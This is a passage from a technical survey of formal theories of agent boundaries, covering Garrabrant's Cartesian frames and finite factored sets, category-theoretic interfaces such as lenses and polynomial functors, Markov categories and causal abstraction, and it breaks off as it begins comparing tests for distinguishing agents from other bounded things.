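### Partitions and factorizations

Suppose a world consists of three lamps, each on or off. It has three objects but eight possible states. A partition sorts the objects into groups, for example lamp 1 in one group and lamps 2 and 3 in the other. A factorization writes the set of states as a product of separate choices. Here there are two choices for lamp 1 and four for lamps 2 and 3 together, which gives 2 × 4 = 8 states.

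Every partition of the objects gives a factorization of the states in this way, but *Boundaries vs Frames* points out that not every factorization comes from a partition of the objects. In a world with only two lamps, the questions "Is lamp 1 on?" and "Do the lamps match?" factor the set of states, because each pair of answers fits exactly one of the four states. But the second question depends on both lamps, so no partition of the lamps gives this factorization. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, counts 1,681 factorizations of a set of eight states. If those are the states of three lamps, only five of the factorizations come from sorting the lamps into groups.

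He prefers factorizations because some agents have no particular location. His examples are genes, memes and algorithms. A chess program, for instance, may run on a phone while a server runs a copy to predict the phone's next move. Like the two unconnected computers that ran the same program, the phone and the server are not independent, so a partition with one on each side does not separate them. A factorization can make "what the program does in this position" a single factor that affects both machines. It can treat a person's choice the same way when her surroundings contain an accurate prediction of it.

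Garrabrant also argues that anyone who starts from a list of objects has already done part of the work, because someone had to divide the world into those objects and may have done it badly. For example, a doctor who misidentifies a symptom may go on to reason about the wrong variables. He admits this argument is weaker than it sounds, because dividing the world into objects and drawing a boundary around some of them are different kinds of task.

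In that post he used "boundary" for a division of objects and "frame" for a division of states. Critch replied that he wanted to keep "boundary" for both, because he also has social boundaries in mind, which are hard to express in terms of particles. He suggested "Cartesian partition" and "Cartesian factorization" instead. Garrabrant agreed to say "boundary" in both cases but saw little benefit in renaming his earlier theory of Cartesian frames.

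### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, defines a Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds as a triple (A, E, ·), where

- A is the set of the agent's options,
- E is the set of the environment's options, and
- · is a function from A × E to W, so that a · e is the world that results from a and e together.

A frame with finitely many options is a matrix, with a row for each option of the agent and a column for each option of the environment. Garrabrant's example is an agent with an umbrella. The letters u and n stand for "umbrella" and "no umbrella", and r and s for "rain" and "sun":

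| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry it | ur | us |
| Never carry it | nr | ns |
| Carry it only in rain | ur | ns |
| Carry it only in sun | nr | us |

An agent that can check the weather before leaving has all four rows. One that cannot has only the top two.

A fact is a set of worlds. "The agent has an umbrella" is the set {ur, us}. The agent can ensure a fact if at least one row lies entirely inside the set, and can prevent it if at least one row lies entirely outside. If it can do both, it controls the fact. Both agents control whether they have an umbrella. "The agent's umbrella choice suits the weather" is the set {ur, ns}, and only the agent with four rows controls it.

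An agent observes a fact S if it can make any choice depend on S. The definition does not refer to sensors. It requires that, for any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent has an option that gives the same world as a₀ whenever the resulting world is in S, and the same world as a₁ whenever it is not. The agent with four rows observes whether it is raining. For instance, it can combine "always" and "never" into "only in rain". The agent with two rows lacks that option, so it observes only the trivial facts, the empty set and W.

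### Why no fact is both controlled and observed

Garrabrant proves that if the environment has at least one option, no fact is both controllable and observable. Suppose S is observable and some column contains both a world inside S and a world outside it. Let a₀ be an option that leads into S in that column and a₁ an option that leads outside S. Because S is observable, the agent has an option that copies a₁ if the result is in S and copies a₀ if it is not. If that option leads into S in this column, it gives the same world as a₁, which is outside S. If it leads outside S, it gives the same world as a₀, which is inside S. Both are contradictions, so every column lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it. But if the agent can control S, one row lies entirely inside S and another entirely outside it, so every column contains both kinds of world.

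In the umbrella example, nobody can follow the policy of carrying an umbrella exactly when they are not carrying one. The theorem concerns a single choice. Someone who has put up an umbrella can see it a moment later and act on what she sees, but describing this later choice requires a new frame in which the umbrella belongs to the environment's options. Garrabrant takes this as a hint of time order, since the facts an agent observes must come before the facts it controls.

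*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes some strange consequences of these definitions. A powerless bystander with only one option observes everything, because any conditional policy takes that same option in every branch. An agent that can pick any world observes only trivial facts. If the umbrella matrix gains a third column, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, the agent no longer controls anything, because none of its options prevents the meteor. But it does "observe" whether the meteor strikes. These results make sense if the question is what a choice can depend on, but observing a fact in this sense does not require any contact with it.

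### Comparing frames

A morphism is a way of translating one frame into another. From (A, E, ·) to (B, F, ⋆), it consists of two functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and f in F.

A morphism from one frame to another translates the first agent's options into the second agent's, and the second environment's options into the first environment's. An option of the first agent and an option of the second environment must lead to the same world whichever of the two is translated. One morphism from the umbrella frame with two rows to the one with four sends "always" to "always" and "never" to "never", and leaves the weather unchanged. No morphism goes in the other direction, because no row of the smaller frame gives the same worlds as "only in rain". Garrabrant interprets a morphism as showing that the second agent is at least as strong as the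 first.

Frames and their morphisms form a category, and mathematicians already knew frames as Chu spaces. Garrabrant contributed the interpretation in terms of agents and environments. The mathematics does not distinguish between the two, because swapping the rows and columns of any frame's matrix produces another valid frame.

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, a paper written for philosophers, explain when two frames describe the same situation. Suppose we only care whether the agent gets wet. The umbrella matrix becomes

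| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry it | dry | dry |
| Never carry it | wet | dry |
| Carry it only in rain | dry | dry |
| Carry it only in sun | wet | dry |

The third row now repeats the first, and the fourth repeats the second. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if deleting all duplicate rows and columns from both leaves frames that differ only in their labels. At this level of detail, the agent that can check the weather is therefore equivalent to the agent that cannot. What an agent can observe depends on how finely W distinguishes between worlds, much as what belongs to a Markov blanket depends on which variables the modeller chooses.

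### Agents inside agents

The same paper defines subagents. One kind has the same environment but fewer options, like a driver who has promised herself not to take the country road. Another kind is a member of a team. Suppose Ann and Bob are each at one end of a table:

| | Bob lifts | Bob rests |
|---|---|---|
| Ann lifts | both ends up | only Ann's end up |
| Ann rests | only Bob's end up | both ends down |

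This is Ann's frame. She controls whether her own end is up. She can prevent both ends from being up, but she cannot ensure that both are up. The frame for the pair has four rows, one for each combination, and a single column, so the pair controls whether both ends are up. Moving Bob from the environment into the agent changes the boundary but not the four worlds.

In general, let f(x, y, z) be the world that results when Ann chooses x from X, Bob chooses y from Y and everything else is z from Z. Ann's frame is then (X, Y × Z, f) and the team's frame is (X × Y, Z, f). Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent, on their broadest definition, comes from combining the two kinds, first restricting the larger agent's options and then picking out a team member. They also allow agents to overlap. A personal assistant can be a subagent of the sales department and of the whole company, but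 not of the finance department.

Frames therefore handle joining better than Markov blankets do. Joining two agents always gives a frame, provided the modeller knows which world results from each combination of choices, whereas two joined blankets may not form a blanket for the pair.

### Factors and histories

A frame divides the possibilities in two, while a finite factored set divides them into any finite number of independent choices, and a time order follows from this division. Formally, a finite factored set is a finite set S with a collection of factors. Each factor sorts the members of S into at least two classes, and choosing one class from every factor always leaves exactly one member of S. For example, if S consists of the four results of tossing two coins, "first coin" and "second coin" are suitable factors.

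Three definitions follow:

- The history of a variable X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors whose values determine X.
- X and Y are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
- X is before Y if h(X) is contained in h(Y), and strictly before Y if h(Y) also contains something more.

The last definition makes sense as a time order because anyone who learns the factors one by one, in any order, can work out X no later than Y.

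*Finite Factored Sets*, the transcript of one of his talks from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked, applies these definitions to the Game of Life. The factors are the cells' starting colours. After one step, a cell's history is the three-by-three block of starting cells centred on it. If two cells in the same row are three columns apart, their blocks do not overlap, so the cells are orthogonal after one step. If they are two columns apart, their blocks share three starting cells, and they are orthogonal only once the colours of those three are known.

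The history of X given an event C is the smallest set of factors that determines X within C and that C does not tie to any factor outside the set. Conditioning adds the second requirement. If two coins are known to match, for example, the first coin determines the second, so the history of the first coin given this fact contains both factors. The definition therefore accounts for colliders, such as the noise in the vacuum cleaner example. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if, for every value of Z, their histories given that value do not overlap.

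### Two bits and whether they match

Let X be the first coin, Y the second, and Z whether they match. If the two coins are the factors, h(X) contains only the first coin, h(Y) contains only the second, and h(Z) contains both. So X and Y are orthogonal, each is strictly before Z, and neither is orthogonal to Z.

If the coins are fair, X and Z are nevertheless statistically independent, since knowing how the first coin landed doesn't change the probability that the two match. This is only because the odds happen to be even. If the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, heads on the first coin makes a match slightly more likely. X and Y, however, are independent whatever the odds.

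The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets says that this difference is general. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if

P(x, z) · P(y, z) = P(x, y, z) · P(z)

for all values x, y and z, and for every distribution P in which the factors are independent of one another. Orthogonality is therefore the kind of conditional independence that survives any change in the odds of the individual factors.

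One can also infer temporal order from statistics. Suppose X is independent of Z, this independence is not a coincidence, and Z is not certain in advance. Then X comes strictly before Y. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in h(X) is in h(Y) or h(Z). X and Z are orthogonal, so h(X) and h(Z) share no factors, and h(X) must be contained in h(Y). If h(X) and h(Y) were equal, then h(Z), which lies within their union, would be contained in h(X). It would therefore be empty, which contradicts the assumption that Z is not certain in advance.

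The misheard coin toss is an example of this, provided the coin is not fair. Let X be the toss, with a 60% chance of heads, let Y be what the friend hears, and let Z be whether she hears correctly. Her mistakes do not depend on the toss, so X and Z are independent. Y and Z are dependent, because she hears heads 60% of the time when she hears correctly and 40% of the time when she doesn't. It follows that the toss came before what she heard. Pearl's method could not draw this conclusion from X and Y alone, because it does not treat whether they match as a separate variable.

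The method fails if the coin is fair, because what she hears is then also independent of whether she hears correctly. The same proof then shows that Y is strictly before X as well, and no factored set satisfies both conclusions. The method has to assume that independence in the data is never a coincidence, which is risky wherever someone has deliberately made the odds equal.

### Factored space models

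Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, restate the theory in terms of random variables and call orthogonality "structural independence". They also prove a stronger version of the theorem. If an independence holds for some set of odds and for all sufficiently small changes to those odds, it is structural. (Their text illustrates coincidental independence with two fair coins, but makes the wrong one unfair. Giving the first coin a 51% chance leaves X and Z independent, and only a bias in the second coin makes them dependent.)

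Garrabrant and colleagues mainly criticize causal graphs, which cannot represent some combinations of independences. Suppose X is a list of the energies of all the particles in a gas, Y is the average energy, and Z is a thermometer reading, equal to Y plus some noise. Z is independent of X given Y, because the reading depends on the particles only through their average energy. Z is also independent of Y given X, because X determines Y. Under d-separation, the standard rule for reading independences off a causal graph, any graph with both of these independences also makes Z independent of X and Y together. But the reading does depend on the gas, so no causal graph can show exactly the independences that hold. They also show how to turn any causal graph into a factored space without losing information, but the gas example shows that the reverse is not always possible.

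This is useful for boundaries that move, because a derived variable such as the grasshopper's skin temperature has a history even though it has no node in a causal graph of places. Suppose the factors are the coin flip that decides the hop, the temperatures of the two landing cells, and a small random error in the nerve. The skin temperature's history contains the coin flip and both cell temperatures. The nerve's history contains these and the error, so the skin temperature comes before the nerve. Once the skin temperature is known, only the error is left in the nerve's history, and the error does not affect the position or the cell temperatures. The skin temperature therefore separates the nerve from the position and the cell temperatures, whatever the odds of the hop and of each temperature. The time order does not settle what it would mean to intervene on the skin temperature.

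Structural independence also shows which of the earlier examples depend on a precise balance. The three beads joined by springs had an exact steady-state blanket only because the noise on all three was equally strong. If the noise on the middle bead has twice the variance of the noise on the others, the outer beads have a correlation of about 0.17 given the middle bead's position. In the flickering lamp example, the two notebooks are independent given the lamp's full history, however strong or weak the noise is. The beads have equally strong noise because they are at the same temperature, but a living thing cannot rely on such a balance.

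An encrypted message shows how this differs from measuring information. Suppose a device reads one bit from someone's brain, flips it if a fair coin lands heads, and broadcasts the result. If nothing else records the toss, the broadcast carries no information about the bit, and Critch's exfiltration is zero. But the bit is in the history of the broadcast, so the two are not structurally independent. Someone worried about privacy may prefer Critch's answer as long as the toss stays unknown, but anyone who finds a record of it can recover the bit from the broadcast.

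The theorems of 2021 and 2024 assume finite sets, but beads and lamps take a continuous range of values. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) extends histories and the fundamental theorem to general probability spaces, including those built from infinitely many independent variables.

### Boundaries with thickness

So far, everything has belonged to either the agent or the environment. A thick boundary belongs to both. In the world of three lamps, let the agent consist of lamps 1 and 2 and the environment of lamps 2 and 3. Each has four possible states, which makes sixteen pairs, but a pair describes a possible world only if both members agree about lamp 2. Eight pairs do. If A and E are the two sets of states and B is the set of states of the shared part, the world is

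W = { (a, e) in A × E : a and e agree on B }.

Garrabrant's own example is continuous and uses the temperature at every point of a plane. A disc in the plane is the agent, everything outside the disc is the environment, and the circle between them is the part they share.

Now fix a state b of the boundary. Let A_b be the agent states that agree with b and E_b the environment states that agree with it. The worlds in which the boundary is in state b are then exactly

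W_b = A_b × E_b.

For a given boundary state, every possible inside state can occur with every possible outside state. This has the same form as the blanket condition, p(a, e | b) = p(a | b) · p(e | b), with sets of possibilities in place of probabilities. If the boundary has only one possible state, W is A × E.

Whether lamp 2 separates lamps 1 and 3 depends on the laws of the world. If a law required an even number of lamps to be on, lamps 1 and 2 together would determine lamp 3, so lamp 2 would no longer separate the other two. Independence of possibilities is weaker than independence of probabilities. If lamps 1 and 3 usually match but don't have to, all eight states are possible and the thick boundary exists, but someone who knows lamp 2 can still learn a good deal about lamp 3 from lamp 1. Variables that are conditionally independent in probability are always conditionally independent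 in possibility, because a product of two positive probabilities is positive.

In general, Garrabrant asks for a stronger condition, that the inside and the outside be orthogonal given the shared part. In a factored set, this means they are independent given the shared part, whatever the probabilities of each factor's values.

### Describing a boundary without finding one

Any matrix of worlds is a Cartesian frame, so the theory allows every way of dividing a world. A rock modelled with one row controls nothing, as expected. But a modeller can also give it two rows, "roll left" and "roll right", and then it controls which way it rolls. The theory starts from the agent's freedom to choose, so the modeller must decide what has that freedom before drawing up the matrix.

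Such a matrix is hard to check against data because only one of its entries ever happens. The others describe what would have happened if the agent or the environment had been different. These entries are useful in decision theory, where an agent choosing between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill needs to know the result of the choice it will not make. A frame includes that result only because its author specified it in advance.

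Factored sets are easier to test because independence has detectable effects on data, but there can be many factorizations to search. A set of 24 states has about 4.5 × 10²¹. A set with a prime number of states has only the trivial factorization, which has a single factor. A world with seven states therefore cannot be divided, while one with eight has 1,680 factorizations besides the trivial one. Garrabrant avoids this oddity by looking for a factored set that could underlie the observations and include details the observer cannot tell apart. For example, if the second of two coin tosses counts only when the first is heads, an observer sees three outcomes, although the two tosses have four possible results.

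In a comment on his own post, Garrabrant says that factored sets cannot represent the direction of entanglement. If the histories of the interior and the exterior share a factor, the two are entangled, but the overlap is the same whichever side influenced the other. The time order helps determine the direction only when one history contains the other. Critch's distinction between infiltration and exfiltration depends on this direction, so factored sets could not replace his measures without an addition.

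Garrabrant says that the work on factored sets was largely about discovering a single correct factorization of the world, and he now also doubts that there is one. The two coins, for example, can be factored into "first coin and second coin" or into "first coin and whether they match". Neither can be broken down further, so no finer factorization underlies them both. The odds may favour one of them, as they did for the misheard coin, but not if all four results are equally likely. Garrabrant expects that we will need to reason with several factorizations at once, such as one for physical organisms and another for algorithms.

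A reader of *Boundaries vs Frames* suggested that Garrabrant wants a language for talking about agents in general, while Critch wants a condition that something must meet to be an agent. Garrabrant's language should be able to describe a gas in thermal equilibrium, even though a good test for agents should detect none in it. On this view, Cartesian frames are not flawed for allowing a rock as an agent, but finding where a particular person ends still requires a test like Critch's to choose among the frames.

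## Interfaces and composition in category theory

Category theorists treat the boundary of a system as an interface that someone declares in advance. A wall socket is a familiar example. Its maker specifies the shape of the holes and the voltage, and any appliance with a matching plug will work without anyone looking behind the wall. In category theory, an interface lists what a system can put out and take in at each step, so one can work out what happens when two systems are running and connected. Cartesian frames (Chu spaces, to mathematicians) also belong to category theory, but a frame is a table of complete outcomes and doesn't list these steps.

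### Systems with declared inputs and outputs

The simplest system of this kind has a set S of internal states, a set O of outputs and a set I of inputs, together with two functions:

readout: S → O

update: S × I → S

The readout function turns the present state into an output in O. The update function takes the present state and an input in I and gives the next state. Together, these two functions, one sending information out and the other bringing it in, form a lens. Niu and Spivak (2023), in *Polynomial Functors*, call O and I the system's interface, because an outsider can observe the outputs and supply the inputs but has no other access to the states.

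A system's hidden state can sometimes be inferred from its inputs and outputs. One of their exercises describes a robot that outputs its location but not its health. The robot loses half its health whenever it moves to a place with a negative x-coordinate. When told to move a certain distance, it covers only a fraction of that distance, equal to its remaining health. Anyone who compares the commands with the movements can therefore work out its health.

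### Wiring two systems together

To join two systems, one feeds the outputs of each into the other as inputs. If their states are s₁ and s₂, one step of the joint system is

(s₁, s₂) → ( update₁(s₁, readout₂(s₂)), update₂(s₂, readout₁(s₁)) )

Take a room and a thermostat. The room's state is its temperature, which it also outputs. The temperature rises by one degree if the input is "on" and falls by one degree if it is "off". The thermostat's state is "on" or "off", which it outputs too. Its next state is "on" if the temperature it receives is below 19 degrees and "off" otherwise. Starting at 18 degrees with the thermostat off, the joint system does this:

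| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 18 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Thermostat | off | on | on | on | off | off | off |

Step 6 is the same as step 0, so the cycle repeats. Neither part would cycle on its own. With a constant input, the room only gets steadily hotter or colder, and the thermostat settles after one step.

Wiring also guarantees one-step separation. The thermostat's next state depends only on its own present state and the room's output. If the thermostat's output is the active boundary and the room's output is the passive boundary, infiltration and exfiltration are both zero. The same is true of any two systems wired in this way, however little of their states is visible in their outputs, and even if each system adds its own fresh randomness at every step.

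Critch and Garrabrant disagreed about which parts of the boundary are actions and which are perceptions. That question doesn't arise here, because every output belongs to exactly one system. The stairwell light, which responds to two switches, would have to be a third system with two inputs.

Two systems wired together, such as a thermostat and a room, can have a shared outer interface. Suppose they form a house that outputs the temperature and takes as input whether the window is open, and the wiring passes "on" to the room only when the thermostat is on and the window is shut. The house is then a system with its own states, outputs and inputs, and one can wire it to a model of the weather without referring to the thermostat. Niu and Spivak call the outer interface a wrapper. Wrappers compose, so wrapping the house and then the street gives the same result as wrapping both at once.

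The readout of a lens depends only on the state, so an input can affect the output only after the device updates its state. This ensures that the wires have consistent values even when devices are connected in a loop. If outputs could respond to inputs instantly, and a device that outputs the opposite of its input were connected in a loop with one that repeats its input, no values for the wires would be consistent.

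### Interfaces that open and close

The inputs a living thing can receive change from moment to moment. Spivak (2022), in *Dynamic Interfaces and Arrangements*, a talk for researchers who work with Friston's ideas, gives the examples of eyes, which take in more when they are open, and of a car's GPS, which receives nothing in a tunnel. He and Niu represent such an interface as a polynomial. It has one term for each output, and the exponent is the set of inputs that the system can receive while it shows that output:

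p = Σ y^I[o], summed over all outputs o

The letter y is a placeholder, not an unknown to solve for. When only the number of inputs matters, the exponent can be that number. In Spivak's example y⁵ + 62y³ + 2y⁰, one output allows five inputs, 62 outputs allow three each, and two outputs allow none.

A cell that can open and close has the interface y + yⁿ. When it is closed, it can receive only one input, which carries no information except that a step has passed. When it is open, it can receive any of n inputs. Suppose the state is a store of 0, 1 or 2 units of food. The cell is closed while it has food, and burns one unit per step. When the store is empty, the cell opens and takes in 0, 1 or 2 units, so n is 3. If it receives 2 units, it stays closed for two steps and then opens. An outsider sees only whether the cell is open or closed, and so can't tell a store of 1 from a store of 2.

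A system with no permitted input can never take another step, unlike a system with one trivial input. Niu and Spivak use the term y⁰, which equals 1, for machines that halt. For example, a cell with the interface y + yⁿ can close, and adding the term 1 to the interface allows the cell to die as well.

The permitted inputs depend on the output and never directly on the hidden state. Niu and Spivak argue that an outsider could detect a change in the available inputs, so the change belongs in the output. This seems reasonable, and it still allows for deception. Someone who has stopped listening but keeps nodding shows the same output as before, so her interface still permits words even though her update ignores them.

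The model has no state between open and closed. A real membrane leaks a little when its channels are shut, but the model's closed cell receives nothing. The list of outputs and inputs is also fixed, so a cell cannot develop a kind of channel that the model's author didn't foresee.

Force is harder to represent. Suppose someone wires a syringe to the cell. The wiring must specify what the cell receives in every case, but a closed cell can receive only the trivial input, so the dose never arrives. The model therefore cannot represent a needle going through a closed membrane. The modeller could add a second input, "pierced", to the closed state, which changes the interface to y² + yⁿ, but "pierced" would then be a permitted input, just as food is.

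### Picking up a piece of chalk

Niu and Spivak give an example in which two interfaces change how they interact. A hand outputs its height (up or down) and whether its fingers are pressed together, and receives the height of a piece of chalk. The chalk outputs its own height and whether it is in the hand's possession. When it is not in the hand's possession, its only input is whether something is pressing it, which can be true only if the hand is at the same height. When it is in the hand's possession, it also receives the hand's height, so it can move with the hand.

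This is close to Bohr's example of the stick that counts as part of a person in some activities and not in others. The polynomial describes exactly what changes when the hand takes hold of the chalk, but it doesn't determine whether the chalk has become part of the person. A modeller can draw a wrapper around both or leave them as two systems, and the joint behaviour is the same.

The wiring can also vary. In another of their exercises, two robots always see each other's location but hear each other's signals only when they are within a distance of 1. Spivak also describes an interface whose outputs are wirings, so a system can rearrange the connections between other systems in response to what flows through them. Examples include a video call in which people mute themselves and a neural network in training, where the error signal that passes through the network also changes the strengths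 of its connections.

### Flows through a boundary

An older line of work starts from random processes in continuous time. John Baez, Brendan Fong and Blake Pollard, in *A Compositional Framework for Markov Processes* (2015), define an open Markov process as one in which probability can flow in or out at certain chosen states. These boundary states are places that a molecule, for example, might be, whereas a Markov blanket consists of variables.

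Suppose molecules cross a membrane at rate k in either direction, so that the net flow is k·(c₁ − c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are the concentrations on the two sides. If two such membranes sit in a row with a compartment between them, the compartment's steady-state concentration is halfway between the outer two, and the flow is (k/2)·(c₁ − c₂). Baez, Fong and Pollard use the term black-boxing for discarding the compartment and keeping only the relation between the outer concentrations and the flow. They prove that, for processes that would reach equilibrium if left alone, black-boxing the parts and then joining them gives the same answer as joining the parts and then black-boxing the whole. The result applies only to steady behaviour, so it does not cover a cell that opens and closes.

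### Conditional independence as a picture

A Markov category is a category whose arrows behave like random processes. In diagrams, a box represents a process, and the wires going in and out of it carry variables. Any wire can be copied or discarded. Copying a wire and discarding one of the copies changes nothing. Discarding every output of a box is equivalent to removing the box and discarding its inputs.

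Running a process and then copying its output can give different results from copying its input and running the process on each copy. For example, tossing a coin and photocopying the result gives two results that always match, while copying the instruction "toss a coin" and following both copies gives two results that may differ. A process is defined as deterministic if copying before or after it makes no difference.

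Fritz and Klingler (2022), in *The d-separation criterion in Categorical Probability*, use a definition of conditional independence based on diagrams instead of formulas. Suppose a process produces X, Y and Z. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if the process can be redrawn so that one box produces Z, which is then copied three times. One copy is an output, one feeds a box that produces X, and one feeds a box that produces Y, with no wire between the X and Y boxes. If Z is the boundary, X the interior and Y the exterior, then the interior and exterior come from separate processes that each receive a copy of the boundary. For ordinary probabilities, this is the same condition as before.

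### The cutting test

Fritz and Klingler also give a way to find out which independences a diagram implies. To test whether Z separates X from Y:

1. Discard every output other than X, Y and Z, and erase any box whose outputs all go to waste.
2. Cut the wires in Z, but leave the boxes at their ends.
3. See whether any route along the remaining wires and boxes, in either direction, still connects X to Y.

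If nothing connects them, Z separates them. For ordinary causal graphs, the test agrees with d-separation.

In the robot vacuum cleaner example, each of the six variables is the output of a box whose inputs are that variable's causes. To test whether the sensor separates the motor from the party next door, one discards the dust, the noise and the baby. The baby's box disappears, and then the noise's box does too, because nothing uses their outputs. Cutting the sensor wire then leaves the motor and the party in different pieces, so the sensor separates them. To test whether the sensor and the noise together separate them, one has to keep the noise. Cutting the noise wire doesn't remove the noise's box, which still connects the wires from the motor and the party. The two are therefore not separated, as one would expect of two causes with a known common effect.

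The same test distinguishes the two kinds of Markov blanket. If two wired systems are drawn over many steps, with new boxes for every step and separate boxes for their starting states, cutting every output wire at every step leaves two disconnected pieces, one for each system. The systems' full histories are therefore independent given the full history of the outputs, which is whole-path separation. Cutting only the present step's output wires leaves the systems connected through earlier ones, so the diagram doesn't guarantee a steady-state blanket. Spivak suggests on one slide, with a question mark, that interfaces are Markov blankets. This holds for whole histories but generally not at a single moment.

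A box can have several outputs, so a single box can represent an event that affects both sides of the boundary at once. For example, if a radio mast sets a bit in a pacemaker and a bit in a receiver to the same random value, one box outputs both bits. Cutting boundary wires never removes that box, so the two sides stay connected.

Both directions of the theorem require a diagram without loops, so feedback has to be unrolled over time. In one direction, any process built in the shape of the diagram has all the independences that the test finds. This requires always being able to generate a joint result one variable at a time, each from those before it, which is possible for finite sets, normal distributions and the usual continuous variables, but not in the most general setting for probability. Conversely, any process with all those independences can be built in the shape of the diagram, provided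 that every wire is observed and no box appears twice.

The last condition is awkward for agents, because a diagram of a thermostat over many steps uses the same box repeatedly. Independences alone can't show that the thermostat follows the same rule at every step.

### Possibilities and unknown surroundings

The definition also applies when a process specifies only which results are possible for each input. Fritz and Klingler describe a Markov category of such processes and show that the theorem holds there too. For example, if X, Y and Z always have the same value, then X and Y are independent given Z, because the value of Z leaves only one possible value for each. If Z is constant, and X and Y always match but can take two values, then X and Y are not independent given Z. The independence of possibilities across Garrabrant's thick boundary is conditional independence in this category.

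Processes can also have inputs to which nobody has assigned probabilities. X is then independent of Y given Z only if a single rule generates X from Z alone, whatever the inputs are. In the example of the gas that seeps through someone's skin at a constant concentration, Critch's infiltration was zero because the concentration never varied. If the concentration is instead an open input, her next interior state must follow from her present interior and boundary by a rule that works for every concentration. The gas makes such a rule impossible, so the condition fails, as it should. The modeller still has to choose which concentrations to include. The test also gives only a yes or no answer, so a negligible leak fails it just as a large one does.

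### Simplifying a model

The example of the grasshopper's skin temperature relied on a link between a detailed causal model and a simpler one. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) expresses that link using Markov categories. It treats a causal graph as a set of empty boxes, and a causal model as a way of filling them with random processes. Each variable in the simpler model corresponds to a group of variables in the detailed one, and a deterministic function computes its value from theirs. As before, simplifying and then running the mechanism must give the same result as running the mechanism and then simplifying.

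They prove that, for ordinary probabilistic models, this is equivalent to a condition on interventions:

p_detailed( b̃ | do(a) ) = p_simple( b̃ | do(ã) )

Here "do(a)" means setting a variable to the value a, and ã is the simple value that a belongs to. The condition must hold for every detailed value a. For example, one can treat a heater's five "on" positions as a single value if and only if they all warm the room equally.

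Abstractions compose, so someone who has checked the steps from molecules to cells and from cells to organs does not need to check the step from molecules to organs.

Englberger and Dhami also identify exactly which simpler graphs have interventions that one can trace back to the original. These are the graphs produced by repeating two moves in any order. The first merges variables, so long as no loop results. The second deletes a variable and connects its causes directly to its effects, unless it directly affects two or more others.

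The flickering lamp shows why common causes are an exception. Its previous brightness affects both notebooks, so a modeller may not delete it.

The basic definition requires the groups of detailed variables to be separate. The grasshopper example does not meet this requirement because the skin and the nerve can each be in any cell of the row, so at any one moment both derived variables depend on the same cells. Englberger and Dhami give a looser version for overlapping concepts. In one example, three concepts correspond to three directions in a plane, so nobody can set all three independently. The skin and the nerve overlap in a similar way, but someone would still have to work out the details for a moving animal.

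Their second variety of abstraction groups values by cause instead of by effect. Suppose there are 100 voters and two advertisements that may or may not run. If the number of yes votes within a group carries all the information about which advertisements ran, one can replace the individual votes with that total. For a boundary, the first variety seems better suited to actions, which matter for their effect on the exterior, and the second to perceptions.

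### Passing predictions out and corrections back

A lens sends something one way and brings something else back, and Bayesian inference has the same shape. Toby St Clere Smithe proved this in *Bayesian Updates Compose Optically* (2020). Take the coin toss that two people in turn mishear one time in ten. If the third person hears heads, she can reason back one link at a time. The friend heard heads with probability 0.9, and the toss then agrees with what the friend heard with probability 0.9, which gives

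0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

for a toss of heads. This matches the 82% agreement between the toss and the third person's version, which treats the two mishearings as a single noisy channel. Smithe's theorem says that inverting the parts and joining the results always agrees with inverting the whole, provided each backward step uses the right prior expectation. For a coin with a 60% chance of heads, the expectation for what the friend hears is 58% heads, and only the forward calculation supplies that number.

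In *Polynomial Life* (2021), Smithe combined this with polynomial interfaces, so that a system's senses can depend on the configuration of its body. The result combines Friston's idea that the interior encodes beliefs with a boundary that can open and close. The modeller still specifies that boundary.

### Where the interface comes from

Joining systems is easy in all of this work because the author specifies the parts and their connections. Finding the parts of a given whole is harder because the same whole can be divided in more than one way. The room and the thermostat together pass through six states in a fixed order. Someone who knew only that order could also describe the cycle as two clocks, one with two positions and the other with three, since each of the six pairs of positions comes up once before the cycle repeats. The two-position clock shows whether the temperature is even or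 odd, and nothing passes between the clocks. Both descriptions are correct, and the theory of lenses gives no reason to prefer the one with a room and a thermostat.

Once someone has picked out a region of a world, the world's laws can determine an interface for it. In the Game of Life, this works for every patch of cells, whether or not it contains an agent. The input can be the one-step boundary that Lewandowski and colleagues define for a patch. For a patch of five by five cells, this boundary is a ring of 24 cells, so there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. The output can be the 16 cells on the patch's edge, since only they affect anything outside in the next step.

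A declared interface can also be wrong. If a model of a person has no input for gas, then in the model gas can't affect her, and if it has one, gas is just another thing she perceives. Neither model can represent gas getting past her boundary. Showing that requires comparing the model with a more detailed one that includes her skin and lungs. If the detailed model predicts something different when the gas is present, the simple model is not an abstraction of it, and the simple model's interface is missing something. Refuting proposed interfaces in this way is probably the best use of the theory for anyone who wants to find real boundaries, since the theory can't produce an interface itself.

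Spivak says he has an accounting system but not the specifics. His list of requirements for bringing Friston's theory into the framework begins with specifying the interfaces of the systems that minimise free energy. Having an interface wouldn't make something one of those systems, since a rock has one too, with its position as the output and pushes as the inputs.

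## Telling agents from other bounded things

A rock has a boundary under most of these definitions. At a steady temperature, its outer layers form a Markov blanket around its core. Influences reach the core only through those layers, so a thick enough surface also gives whole-path separation. Even Pearson's disks had blankets, though they contained no object. Identifying agents therefore requires a further test. Researchers have proposed several, which one can compare by applying them to a rock, a bacterium, a company and the thermostat that switches on below 19 degrees.

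### Decisions that keep a boundary in being

Critch's fourth condition for a living system is that it makes decisions that keep all four conditions true. He represents the decisions by a rule r that takes the present interior V, active boundary A and passive boundary P, and gives probabilities for the next interior and active boundary:

r(v′, a′ | v, a, p)

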